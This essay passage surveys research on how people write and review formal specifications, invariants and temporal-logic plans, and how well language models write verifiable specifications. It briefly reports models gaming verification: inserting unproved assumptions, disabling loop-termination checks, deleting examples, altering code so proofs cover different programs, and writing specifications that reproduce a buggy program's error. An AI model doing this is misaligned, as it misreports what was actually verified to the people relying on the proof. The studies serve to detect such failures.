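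Students and game players could safely guess at invariants until a verifier accepted one, because the goal and the program stayed the same. Guessing is riskier for users who can change the goal or the model.

Suppose the depot's owner can't get a verifier to accept a + b ≤ 100 and tries a ≤ 100 instead. Shipping lowers a and delivering doesn't change it, so the new claim is inductive and the proof succeeds immediately. But the new claim doesn't limit what the store holds. The owner could also keep the original claim and add a rule to the model that the store refuses any delivery that would break it. The verifier gives the same result whether or not the real store adopts this rule, but the system is safer only if it does. Otherwise, the change just hides the problem.

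None of these studies measured how often people make such changes. Runge and colleagues fixed the preconditions and postconditions, so their students could change only the code and the invariants. The best evidence comes from *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (2025), for which Gamboa, Reese and colleagues observed and interviewed 19 users of LiquidHaskell. This tool lets programmers attach logical conditions to types in the language Haskell, for example to require that an integer be greater than 0. Twelve participants were new to the tool and seven had used it in projects.

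One of the experienced users added a definition, and every property in the program passed. The definition contradicted another one, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the depot's model required t to be 0 and also greater than 0, no state would satisfy it. A verifier could then prove a + b ≤ 100, but also a + b ≤ 5. This user found the mistake, but someone relieved to see the errors disappear might not have looked for one. A simple safeguard is to have the verifier try to prove something obviously false. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

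Other participants wrote specifications that were too weak. In one exercise they had to specify an operation that removes the item at the front of a queue. One new user required only that the queue be shorter afterwards, when it should be shorter by exactly one. An operation that removed half of a long queue would also satisfy this. Three new users repeatedly wrote such weak postconditions and realised it only when they saw the solutions. Nothing suggests that they weakened a stronger specification to get it accepted, but the verifier accepted the weak ones, so they had no reason to recheck them. Another participant rechecked the specification after every success, because it could have passed by being too permissive.

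Gamboa and colleagues had also planned an exercise in which people would work out a complex invariant themselves. They dropped it because people in the trial sessions spent more than 30 minutes on it. In the final version, the researchers supplied most of the invariants.

Tests can expose some weak specifications. In the study of the Dafny assistant, each program came with examples of correct results, and Dafny had to prove these from the contract alone, ignoring the code. One program searches a list for x and returns its position, counting from 0, or −1 if x isn't there. A language model wrote this contract:

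- If the answer is −1, then x is not in the list.
- If the answer is 0 or more, then x is at that position.

The program meets this contract, but the contract is too weak, even though both clauses look right. One of the examples searches for 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3, where the answer must be 1. Dafny couldn't prove this because neither clause rules out an answer of −2. Adding a requirement that the answer is never below −1 solved the problem. Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by one model and found seven in which the code satisfied the contract but the examples showed that the contract was too weak.

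They also guarded against models that try to pass by other means, such as inserting unproved assumptions, turning off the check that a loop stops, or deleting the examples. A person in a hurry could do the same. The examples work as a safeguard only if somebody who knows what the program should do wrote them, and whoever is trying to get the proof accepted can't change them.

### Where experienced users look

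Mugnier and colleagues spoke to 14 Dafny users, ten of whom reviewed their co-workers' work or had it reviewed. These ten focused mostly on specifications and generally didn't read proofs, since the machine had already checked them. This is sensible, and it suggests that a plan reviewer with a trustworthy verifier could often skip the inductive invariant and concentrate on the goal and the assumptions.

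One useful trick for these reviewers is to look for preconditions that the proof doesn't need. In the percentage example, the contract requires the percentage to be at most 100, but the answer would be non-negative without this limit. Whoever wrote the precondition probably wanted another guarantee, for instance that the answer is no larger than x. The reviewer can then ask for that guarantee to be added to the contract.

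Even the stronger contract leaves room for a misunderstanding. For x = 50 and a discount of 20%, "applyDiscount" returns 10, the amount of the discount, but a shopkeeper might expect a method with that name to return the reduced price, 40. Both numbers are between 0 and 50, so both satisfy the contract, and only someone who knows what the shop wants can tell which is right.

For this reason, most of the teams also tested their verified programs. One participant's team, which was replacing an existing system, first tested the new program on large numbers of random inputs. They then ran it alongside the old one on real data for months and found another seven or eight cases where the two gave different answers.

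## Judging whether a specification makes a robot's plan safe

A contract like the one for "applyDiscount" describes a single result, but a specification for a robot's plan also has to cover when things must happen and what must never happen over many steps. Roboticists often write such specifications in temporal logic, partly because they believe people can read it. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested this belief in two experiments in which people decided whether every plan that met a specification would succeed safely. Participants did badly at this task, which is much closer to a plan reviewer's job than writing a loop invariant is.

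### Always, eventually and until

A trace is the sequence of states that a system goes through as it runs. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for statements about traces. Besides ordinary words such as "and" and "not", it has four main operators, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, explain roughly as follows:

| Operator | Meaning | Example at the depot |
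|---|---|---|
| always x | x is true now and in every later state | always a + b ≤ 100 |
| eventually x | x is true now or in some later state | eventually b = 100 |
| next x | x is true in the next state | next t = 10 |
| x until y | y is true now or later, and x is true in every state before that | b = 0 until t > 0 |

An invariant is a statement that is true with "always" in front of it, whatever the system does. "Eventually" can express requirements that no invariant can. For example, "eventually b = 100" rules out leaving the stock on lorries forever. The depot's invariants allow this because each state is acceptable by itself.

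Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds time limits and measured quantities. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote a rule that another team's software had learned from data. It combines three statements:

- P: z is always below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.
- Q: v is always at least 3.31 from time 473 to time 490.
- R: y is below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491.

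Siu and colleagues call the rule (P ∧ Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ R) a simple case, where ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and ¬ is "not". It means that if P is true, Q must be true, and if P is false, R must be true. This translation is exact, but a reader can't learn from it what the rule is for, or what could still go wrong in a system that satisfies it.

Robots already use such specifications. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses STL to connect a model that interprets instructions and images with a robot that moves objects on a table. The software checks the specification while the robot works and makes a new plan if necessary.

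Many researchers also recommend temporal logic because, they say, people can understand it. Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited research on human understanding to support it, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

### Will every permitted plan win?

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults. Some belonged to research groups in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems), and others were volunteers from the general public. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods.

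The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team's robots had to reach a flag, bring it home and avoid any red robots, which never moved. After learning the rules and the notation, and practising with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting map and a specification, and there were three possible answers:

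- The specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that meets it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because blue can meet it and still lose.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a specification requires the blue robot always to keep away from the red one and eventually to reach the flag. A reader may picture the blue robot taking the flag and carrying it home, which meets the specification and wins. But a robot that reaches the flag and then stands still also meets the specification but doesn't win, so the specification is invalid.

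A valid specification must satisfy Meets(p) ⇒ Wins(p) for every plan p. This has the same form as the sufficiency condition for an invariant, I(s) ⇒ Good(s), with plans in place of states. At least one plan must meet the specification, because otherwise the implication holds trivially, as it does for a contradictory model of the depot.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. Answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Siu and colleagues don't discuss this second comparison.

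That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Someone who approves everything never catches a bad specification, and the participants caught some. Answers that rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason also count as wrong in the 45% figure, though that mistake would do no harm in a real review. Siu and colleagues don't report how often participants were right only about whether to approve or reject.

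Participants mostly erred by approving unsafe specifications. They gave more right than wrong answers when a specification was valid, but more wrong than right answers when it allowed blue to lose, and both differences were large (0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it, which would lead them to approve the specification in the flag example. The Korean students who judged Daikon's invariants also did worse on false statements than on true ones.

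Overall, participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases, with no significant difference. They tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28), and some of them did poorly. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists usually write specifications or build tools that use them, and may have little practice looking for ways around them.

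Participants saw each specification as either the raw formula, indented English text, or a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the form made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. A clear English version of a formula may make a plan reviewer's work more pleasant without making it more accurate.

### Asking reviewers to draw plans

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them explore more might help. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 adults and a simpler game. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red robot. Each person judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid".

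One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other two had to draw plans first, a form of active learning. To answer "valid", they had to draw three plans that met the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that met the specification and lost. In one of these two groups, the software also gave feedback by rejecting any plan that didn't meet the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
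|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. People who drew plans spent about twice as long on the task for little or no benefit. But after Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up, each group had only about 15 members, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

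The rise from 45% to 65% doesn't show that people got better at the task, because the second experiment had two possible answers instead of three, which raises the score from guessing from 33% to 50%. As a rough correction, if participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18% of cases in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the second experiment used a different game and left out people who had given up. Its specifications were also longer (43 to 97 symbols, compared with 17 to 49), which should have made the task harder.

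Drawing plans may have failed to help because winning plans are weak evidence that a specification is valid. However many of them a participant draws, a single losing plan that meets the specification makes it invalid. Suppose the specification requires the robot to avoid the red robot and reach the goal within 40 steps. A participant could draw plans that arrive after 12, 15 and 20 steps, all of which win, and answer "valid", even though a plan that arrives after 35 steps also meets the specification and loses.

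The drawings fit this explanation. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn plans that met it. They had apparently understood the individual requirements but missed the loophole. Other people misunderstood the requirements themselves. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification, and the software rejected 108 of the 506 plans that the other group drew.

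Hurley and colleagues did not reproduce the bias towards approval. In their experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The bias is therefore less certain than the low accuracy. Their results did support the other main warning, because people in all three groups were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

One participant described the promising method of imagining that the robot wanted to be caught. If the specification left the robot no way to be caught, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Leveson's backward search from dangerous states is based on the same idea. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

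Software could also look for loopholes in a specification. STL can measure how narrowly a plan meets a requirement. If a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and gets no closer than 2.1 metres, it passes by 0.1 metres. Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers a varied set of plans that only just pass, since these are the most likely to reveal that the specification allows something people don't want.

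### Misreading short formulas

Reviewers have to read a specification correctly before they can look for loopholes in it. Greenman and colleagues began studying how people read LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

They first used the answers of 90 students at an American university to develop their questions. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had previously encountered LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and mostly concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

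| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which is somewhat reassuring for plan reviewers. But even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven, and a robot's specification may contain dozens of clauses.

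Many people misunderstood "until". The formula "x until y" requires y to happen at some point, but about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that x could continue forever. At the depot, "b = 0 until t > 0" is false if the depot never ships anything. Suppose a specification requires a robot to patrol until the alarm sounds. A reviewer who makes this mistake might assume that a quiet night is fine, but the robot can meet the specification only if the alarm sounds, so a planner might set off the alarm.

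Even specialists make mistakes with the "until" operator. Hurley and colleagues' appendix defines it with its two sides swapped, although this didn't affect their experiment, which never used the operator. Greenman and colleagues write that "(always red) until (not red)" can never be true, but it is true whenever the red light is off in the first state, because there are no earlier states in which "always red" has to hold.

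Another exercise asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A common answer was:

eventually (red and next (always not red))

Consider a trace in which the light is off, on, off, on, and then off forever. In the fourth state, the light is on and stays off from the next state onwards, so the formula is true. But the light has been on twice. People who wrote this formula seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time", when it allows any time. A correct answer is:

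(not red) until (red and next (always not red))

This formula is false for the same trace. It requires the light to be off in every state before one in which the light is on and never comes on again. The fourth state is the only such state, but the light was also on in the second.

Twelve of the 57 students and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If the formula were meant to let a robot enter a hospital ward only once, it would instead let the robot enter any number of times, as long as there was a last time. A reviewer who shared the writer's misunderstanding would approve the formula.

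*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports that 14 people across its groups made the same mistake. One group was 24 people recruited through a research symposium on temporal logic. They got 20% of their English descriptions and 34% of their formulas wrong, although many had only 15 minutes.

That study also covered traces that end, as most robot plans do. One formula requires every state with the red light on to be followed by a state with it off and then one with it on again. On an endless trace, this makes the light blink forever once it has come on. A trace that ends can't satisfy the formula if the light ever comes on, because each "on" state requires another two states later. In seven answers, participants missed this and wrote only that the trace must have at least three states. For a plan that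 ends, a planner could satisfy the formula only by never turning the light on.

### Everyday logic in formal notation

People make mistakes with "if", "all" and "some" as well as with temporal operators. Researchers found this with Z, a notation that describes a system's states and operations using sets and ordinary logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998), in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew Z and had some training in logic. They were mostly university staff, with an average of 4.6 years' experience of Z.

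One question concerned a program that monitors a nuclear reactor. According to the specification, if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the program does not report "OK". Participants were told that the program had not reported "OK" and asked what this showed about the temperature. The correct answer was "nothing", because the rule allows other reasons for not reporting "OK". Concluding that the temperature was too high means reasoning backwards from the rule, a mistake that up to 45% of participants made in some versions of this type of question. When they only had to reason forwards, from a high temperature to the missing "OK", 98% of answers were correct.

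The wording of a rule can therefore affect how well people use it. In another example, a missile system has the rule "if the missile's position is not the target's, report a miss". Someone who sees the report "hit" has to work out that the positions were the same. If "hit" and "miss" are the only possible reports, the rule "if the report is a hit, the positions are the same" has the same meaning but takes less work to apply. Vinter and colleagues built a statistical model from their results. It predicts that the second version would reduce an expert's chance of error from 4.4% to 0.5%, but these numbers are only a rough guide because the model explained just 18% of the variation in answers.

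In this experiment, people given questions about realistic subjects such as reactors answered 90% correctly, compared with 79% for people given the same questions about colours and shapes. But in the other experiments, people with abstract questions often did better. Familiar subjects can encourage readers to rely on what they know about the world instead of what the specification requires. Vinter's thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications* (1998), concludes that the wording and the reader's experience both influence how people reason about Z. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997), from the same project, reports similar errors with "all" and "some". Confusing those two words could lead someone to approve a capture-the-flag specification because some plan wins, even if not all plans do.

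Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, are more optimistic. They tested 25 students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria who had studied Z for about two months. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols and 79% of those about "if … then" statements. They scored 83% on simple "if … then" statements, but only 66% when one such statement contained another, as often happens in specifications for robots. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their results cast doubt on the earlier findings. But the 83% score is well within the range Vinter and colleagues found, so the two teams seem to disagree mainly about whether such a score is good.

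The students did worst on operations with incomplete descriptions, where 63% of answers were correct. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs. In a program, a variable keeps its value unless an instruction changes it. In Z, if the description of an operation allows the state to change but doesn't mention a variable, that variable can take any value.

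Suppose a specification for the depot states only that delivering q units raises b by q. A programmer would assume that t, the number of units in transit, stays the same. If it did, the same goods could arrive twice. But the specification actually allows t to take any value. Either way, it needs another clause stating that t falls by q. Students at Åbo often left out a similar clause, about what stays unchanged, when they wrote their own invariants.

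### How the games differ from a real review

Real reviews would be harder than these experiments in some ways. The maps were small, the red robots never moved, and even the longest specification had fewer than 100 symbols. The researchers also set the winning conditions, so each case had a definite answer that a computer could have found. A reviewer of a hospital robot would have no such conditions to check against and would first have to work out what the hospital wants.

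In other ways, the participants were at a disadvantage. They had only brief training, whereas an organisation could train its reviewers for months. A wrong answer cost them 67 cents in the first experiment and $2 in the second, and people responsible for a dangerous machine may take more care. Experience might also help, since people who had used Z for longer made fewer mistakes in the experiment with "if", although the correlation was moderate (0.41). Greenman's group has turned its findings into training material, and brownplt's free *LTL Tutor* adapts its exercises to each learner's mistakes.

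The participants also judged specifications of whole plans, not inductive invariants. Inductive invariants might be easier to judge in one respect, because a reviewer can look for a single bad state that the invariant allows instead of imagining a sequence of moves. But the reviewer would also have to judge whether every permitted step preserves the invariant, and neither game tested whether people can do that.

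People can do better when the question suits them. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface that let people with no training in logic search for particular behaviour by a simulated driver. It translated their choices into temporal logic and showed them matching examples. Most participants searched successfully, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" and some ignored part of the specification.

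Their task was easier than that of the capture-the-flag players, because they had to find examples of one kind of behaviour rather than rule out every bad plan. A plan reviewer could use a similar interface to ask for a permitted plan in which the robot reaches the flag but never brings it home. If the software finds one, the reviewer can reject the specification. If it searches every possibility and finds no such plan, it has done the part people found hardest, but only for the failure the reviewer asked about.

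## Reviewing specifications written by language models

A plan reviewer has no answer key, unlike the researchers who ran the capture-the-flag experiments. The specification may come from a language model, perhaps the same one that wrote the plan. Even if a verifier confirms that the plan meets the specification, the reviewer must still decide whether the specification describes what people wanted.

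### Why someone still has to read the specification

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can determine whether a specification matches what they intended, because that intent exists only in their head. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a model could write a specification for either and a program that provably meets it.

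Many people already accept AI-written code without reading it, so Lahiri expects specifications to become the main thing they review. Lahiri suggests that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of single-function specifications, which would make the review manageable. Suppose the depot's software has dozens of operations for shipping, delivering, returning and recounting goods. A reviewer can read the invariant a + b + t = 100 and t ≥ 0 once, and the verifier checks every operation against it. Without the invariant, each operation's contract would have to state that no units appear or vanish.

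This is plausible, but Lahiri cites no test of whether people review better this way. ClassInvGen, a tool Lahiri helped develop, writes better class invariants than Daikon, but that isn't evidence of how well people read them. The reviewer also needs a statement of what delivering should achieve, because the depot's invariant would hold even if no goods ever arrived.

### Contracts that verify but require too little

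Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, describe a Java method that swaps the case of a letter, turning a into A and B into b, and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this contract for it:

- Precondition: the character is somewhere from A to z in the computer's character order, which puts capitals before small letters.
- Postcondition: if the character is a small letter, the result is a capital letter.

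A verifier proved that the method meets the contract, but a method that turned a into Q, or B into a question mark, would meet it too. To notice this, a reviewer has to ask which capital letter the result must be, and what the contract requires for characters that the postcondition doesn't mention. The precondition, on the other hand, is too strict, because it forbids characters such as + and ~, which the method handles correctly.

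Misu and colleagues looked for faults in 14,934 verified specifications, about 95% of them written by language models. For each method, they took five inputs with their correct results and altered each result in up to five ways, for example by adding 1. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct results and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. About 23% had no postcondition at all. In 5.6%, the model had changed the program, so the proof applied to different code.

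Most of these specifications came from older or smaller models. A newer model, GPT-6.1 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did better. On one set of 120 methods, it produced verified specifications for 88% and adequate ones, by the same standard, for 60%. On a harder set, it produced verified specifications for 74% and adequate ones for 25%.

Houdini, the older tool that discards whatever a verifier refutes, had the highest verification rate on the first set, 94%, but produced adequate specifications for only 2% of the methods. It kept every precondition it tried, because a verifier assumes preconditions are true and so never refutes them. In 91% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the preconditions together ruled out every valid input, so the contract never applied and any program would satisfy it.

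### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

Those methods were all correct, but a reviewer can't assume that code is correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 500 correct and 903 wrong programs based on people's entries in programming contests. They gave each program and the contest's description of the task to three language models and asked for a specification, without revealing whether the program was correct. If the program is wrong, the proof that it meets a faithful specification should fail.

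An invented example shows how the proof can succeed instead. A program should return the largest number in a non-empty list, but it starts its search at 0, so it returns 0 for the list −3, −5. A faithful specification requires the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as every entry. The program fails this specification, but it passes if the model leaves out the first requirement. It also passes if the model follows the code and changes that requirement to "the result is in the list or is 0". A reviewer could easily mistake "or is 0" for a sensible rule about empty lists.

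Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the other specifications contained notation errors, misdescribed the task or were too complicated to classify. Together, the models wrote 185 specifications that let a wrong program pass, and 111 of these reproduced the program's error. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running tests, and the results agreed only moderately with the judgements of people who read a sample.

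The results can be used to estimate what a successful proof is worth. The last column of this table assumes that half of all programs are correct:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

With the weakest model, then, a proof raises the chance that the program is correct only from 50% to 61%. HoarePrompt, a less formal method, did better. In it, a model describes in plain language what is true at each point of the program, then judges whether the program does what the task requires. With this method, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones, out of 557 of the programs. By the same calculation, 93% of the programs it accepted would be correct. The other two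 models also did better with HoarePrompt. The proofs were sound, but they often proved something other than what the task required.

Specifications that stay close to the code can even be easier to verify than ones that follow the task. One correct program counted the cells in a diamond shape with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. The task defined the shape as starting with a single cell, with each larger version adding every cell that shares a side with the previous one, giving 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the task, it wrote a specification that followed the task's definition and was easier to compare with the task, but the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matched.

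### Ratings and errors found

In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a tool of the same name that uses language models to write specifications for C programs. They recruited nine master's and eight doctoral students who had learned the notation in their courses. For each of 14 functions, the students read one specification written by hand and four from different tools, without knowing which was which. They rated each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and on how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

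| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures what was intended |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |

The students could tell an almost empty specification from a substantial one. AutoSpec often produced trivial statements, such as that a counter stays between 0 and n, and received low marks. But the differences among the top three were not statistically significant, and the ratings don't show whether students would have noticed a missing requirement, because Ma and colleagues planted no errors and didn't ask anyone to find any. In another part of the study, SpecSyn's specifications covered about 76% of what hand-written ones required. The students may have missed such gaps, or the specifications for the 14 functions may have had few.

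Each item paired a specification with the function's code, so the students had to work out from the code what the function was meant to do. If a specification repeated a mistake in the code, it would have matched the code exactly, and the students might have given it a 5.

People's ratings can differ from their accuracy, as the STL experiments showed for specifications in English. When Kaufman and colleagues tested whether programmers could detect wrong postconditions, the programmers recognised only about half of them.

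Experts working carefully may do better. Two doctoral students with seven years' experience of Java rated 100 of the verified specifications in Misu and colleagues' study. They agreed closely on which were complete (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and fairly well on which were adequate overall (0.75). Their agreement doesn't establish that the ratings were accurate, and the study had no independent answers to check them against.

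Lahiri gives an example that experts got wrong. It is a specification by GPT-4 for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- The result contains no element twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". But a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because neither clause requires the result to include anything. The first clause should require an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. An automatic check of the experts' labels found this mistake and two other mislabelled specifications, as well as two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

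### Checking a specification against examples

That automatic check used examples. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification should reject an empty list in its place, but GPT-4's accepts it. A reviewer who can give the correct results for a few inputs can leave the rest of the check to software, without having to spot the gap in the clauses.

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri also worked on, has the user judge results like these. A model writes several versions of a program, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which they give different results, then shows the user a result to accept or reject. For a program that finds the common elements of two lists, it might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the result 2, 2. A user who rejects this result has decided that it shouldn't contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the versions that produce them. Dalrymple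 and colleagues suggested a similar aid for safety specifications.

Fifteen professional developers tested TiCoder on short benchmark problems. They judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and found the work less mentally demanding with it. The study was small and the developers were judging programs, not specifications, but the improvement in accuracy was large. Drawing plans made little difference in the STL experiment, but people there chose their own examples, whereas TiCoder looks for the inputs most likely to reveal a disagreement.

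Language models can write the examples too. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave GPT-5 43 requirements in English and asked for situations that each one allows or forbids. The requirements came from exercises for students learning Alloy, the language in which Zave modelled Chord. Of the 258 examples GPT-5 wrote, 96% were right. Cunha and Macedo then ran examples against thousands of wrong specifications, mostly by students. One allowed and one forbidden situation per requirement missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average, and five of each missed 6.4%. These miss rates cover only the requirements for which every example was right, which was 35 of the 43 in the test with five of each.

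One of the requirements was that only students can be enrolled in courses. The most common mistake was to write that no professor is enrolled. The students who made it assumed that nobody can be both a student and a professor. An enrolled student who isn't a professor and an enrolled professor who isn't a student don't expose the mistake, because the wrong specification gives the right answer for both. An enrolled person who is both, or neither, would expose it.

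Examples are less useful when the requirement is ambiguous. Another requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues. The exercise meant professors who teach a course together, but many students took "colleagues" to mean any other professor. GPT-5 made the same mistake in nine of its examples. If one model writes both the specification and the examples, they can agree because they share a misunderstanding. Somebody who knows the intended meaning still has to check the examples, and Cunha and Macedo didn't test how well people do this.

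Examples also help models write specifications. Misu and colleagues gave Codex its drafts' scores on some examples, then judged the final versions on different ones. The share of methods with adequate specifications rose from 60% to 75% on one set and from 25% to 41% on the other. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, improved less. The share of its specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74% on the first set and from 68% to 45% on the second, because stronger requirements are harder to prove.

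### Guiding the reviewer with questions

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates the whole program into structured English that people can read without knowing how to program, whereas an example covers only one input. The translation mostly follows fixed rules, so it is less likely than a model's summary to leave out an awkward detail. A language model then compares the English with the user's original request and writes questions about places where they may differ, such as whether the program should return a default value or report an error when something goes wrong. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the text or explain what they meant. A model then corrects the code, and a verifier checks properties taken from the approved text.

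Before this was tested on people, two experienced programmers examined 394 bugs in programs written by two models. They judged that 325 of the bugs were visible in the English version, and that a reader could usually recognise one from the faulty line and a few lines around it. But the programmers had the failed tests and error messages, so they knew something was wrong, which a reviewer often doesn't know.

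Eight people took part in the main user study, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each worked on eight tasks, using each of four methods twice:

- the guided questions about the English version
- TiCoder's tests
- questions about the request before the model writes any code
- comments in the code, which the user can edit

One person from each group tried each method on each task, so every method had 16 attempts. Six of the tasks were general programming problems that the model's first program had failed to solve, and two came from finance.

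Participants rated the guided method highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in the result. They found it less laborious than TiCoder or editing comments. It slowed them down noticeably on short tasks. On longer ones, it usually produced more correct programs than faster methods did, and took less time than similarly accurate methods.

In Yuan and colleagues' main result, the share of correct programs rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the benchmark. This result came from simulated users, which were language models that could see a correct solution, so what the program should do was never in doubt. The real participants used GPT-5.4, and their success rate was between those of simulated users working with GPT-5.4 and with a DeepSeek model. With 16 attempts per method, that rate is only a rough indication of how well people would do.

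The method also depends on asking the right questions. When Yuan and colleagues removed the links between sentences in the request and lines of the English version, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 92% to 72%. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per general task but 86 per finance task, and just over half of the finance questions led to a change in the code. A reviewer who has to answer 86 questions may accept suggestions without much thought.

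### A theorem that was slightly too weak

In autumn 2026, five physicists reviewed a formal statement with no reference answer to compare it with. OpenAI had sent them an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced that David Gross would chair the group. Lausson's (2026) *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* reports that the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and came with 1,147 pages that the group planned to publish later.

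The committee concentrated on whether the proof addressed the right problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in Lean with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the informal proof.

Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak. It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, and Lean could not have revealed this gap. The depot's claim a + b + t = 100 has the same defect without t ≥ 0. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the proof passed them.

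This is good evidence that experts can find and repair a specification that is too weak. But the committee had advantages that few plan reviewers will have. Its members were specialists with weeks to examine one result, and physics already had standard definitions to compare it with. Even so, they came under pressure to hurry because they were withholding the proof while they checked it. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material before finishing their review, and marked each item as unassessed.

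Most AI-written proofs will get far less attention. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error, the kind of mistake Lean is good at catching, has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But the post warns against relying on AI-written Lean code without first running certain tests, which nobody had done systematically for OpenAI's papers by 12 November.
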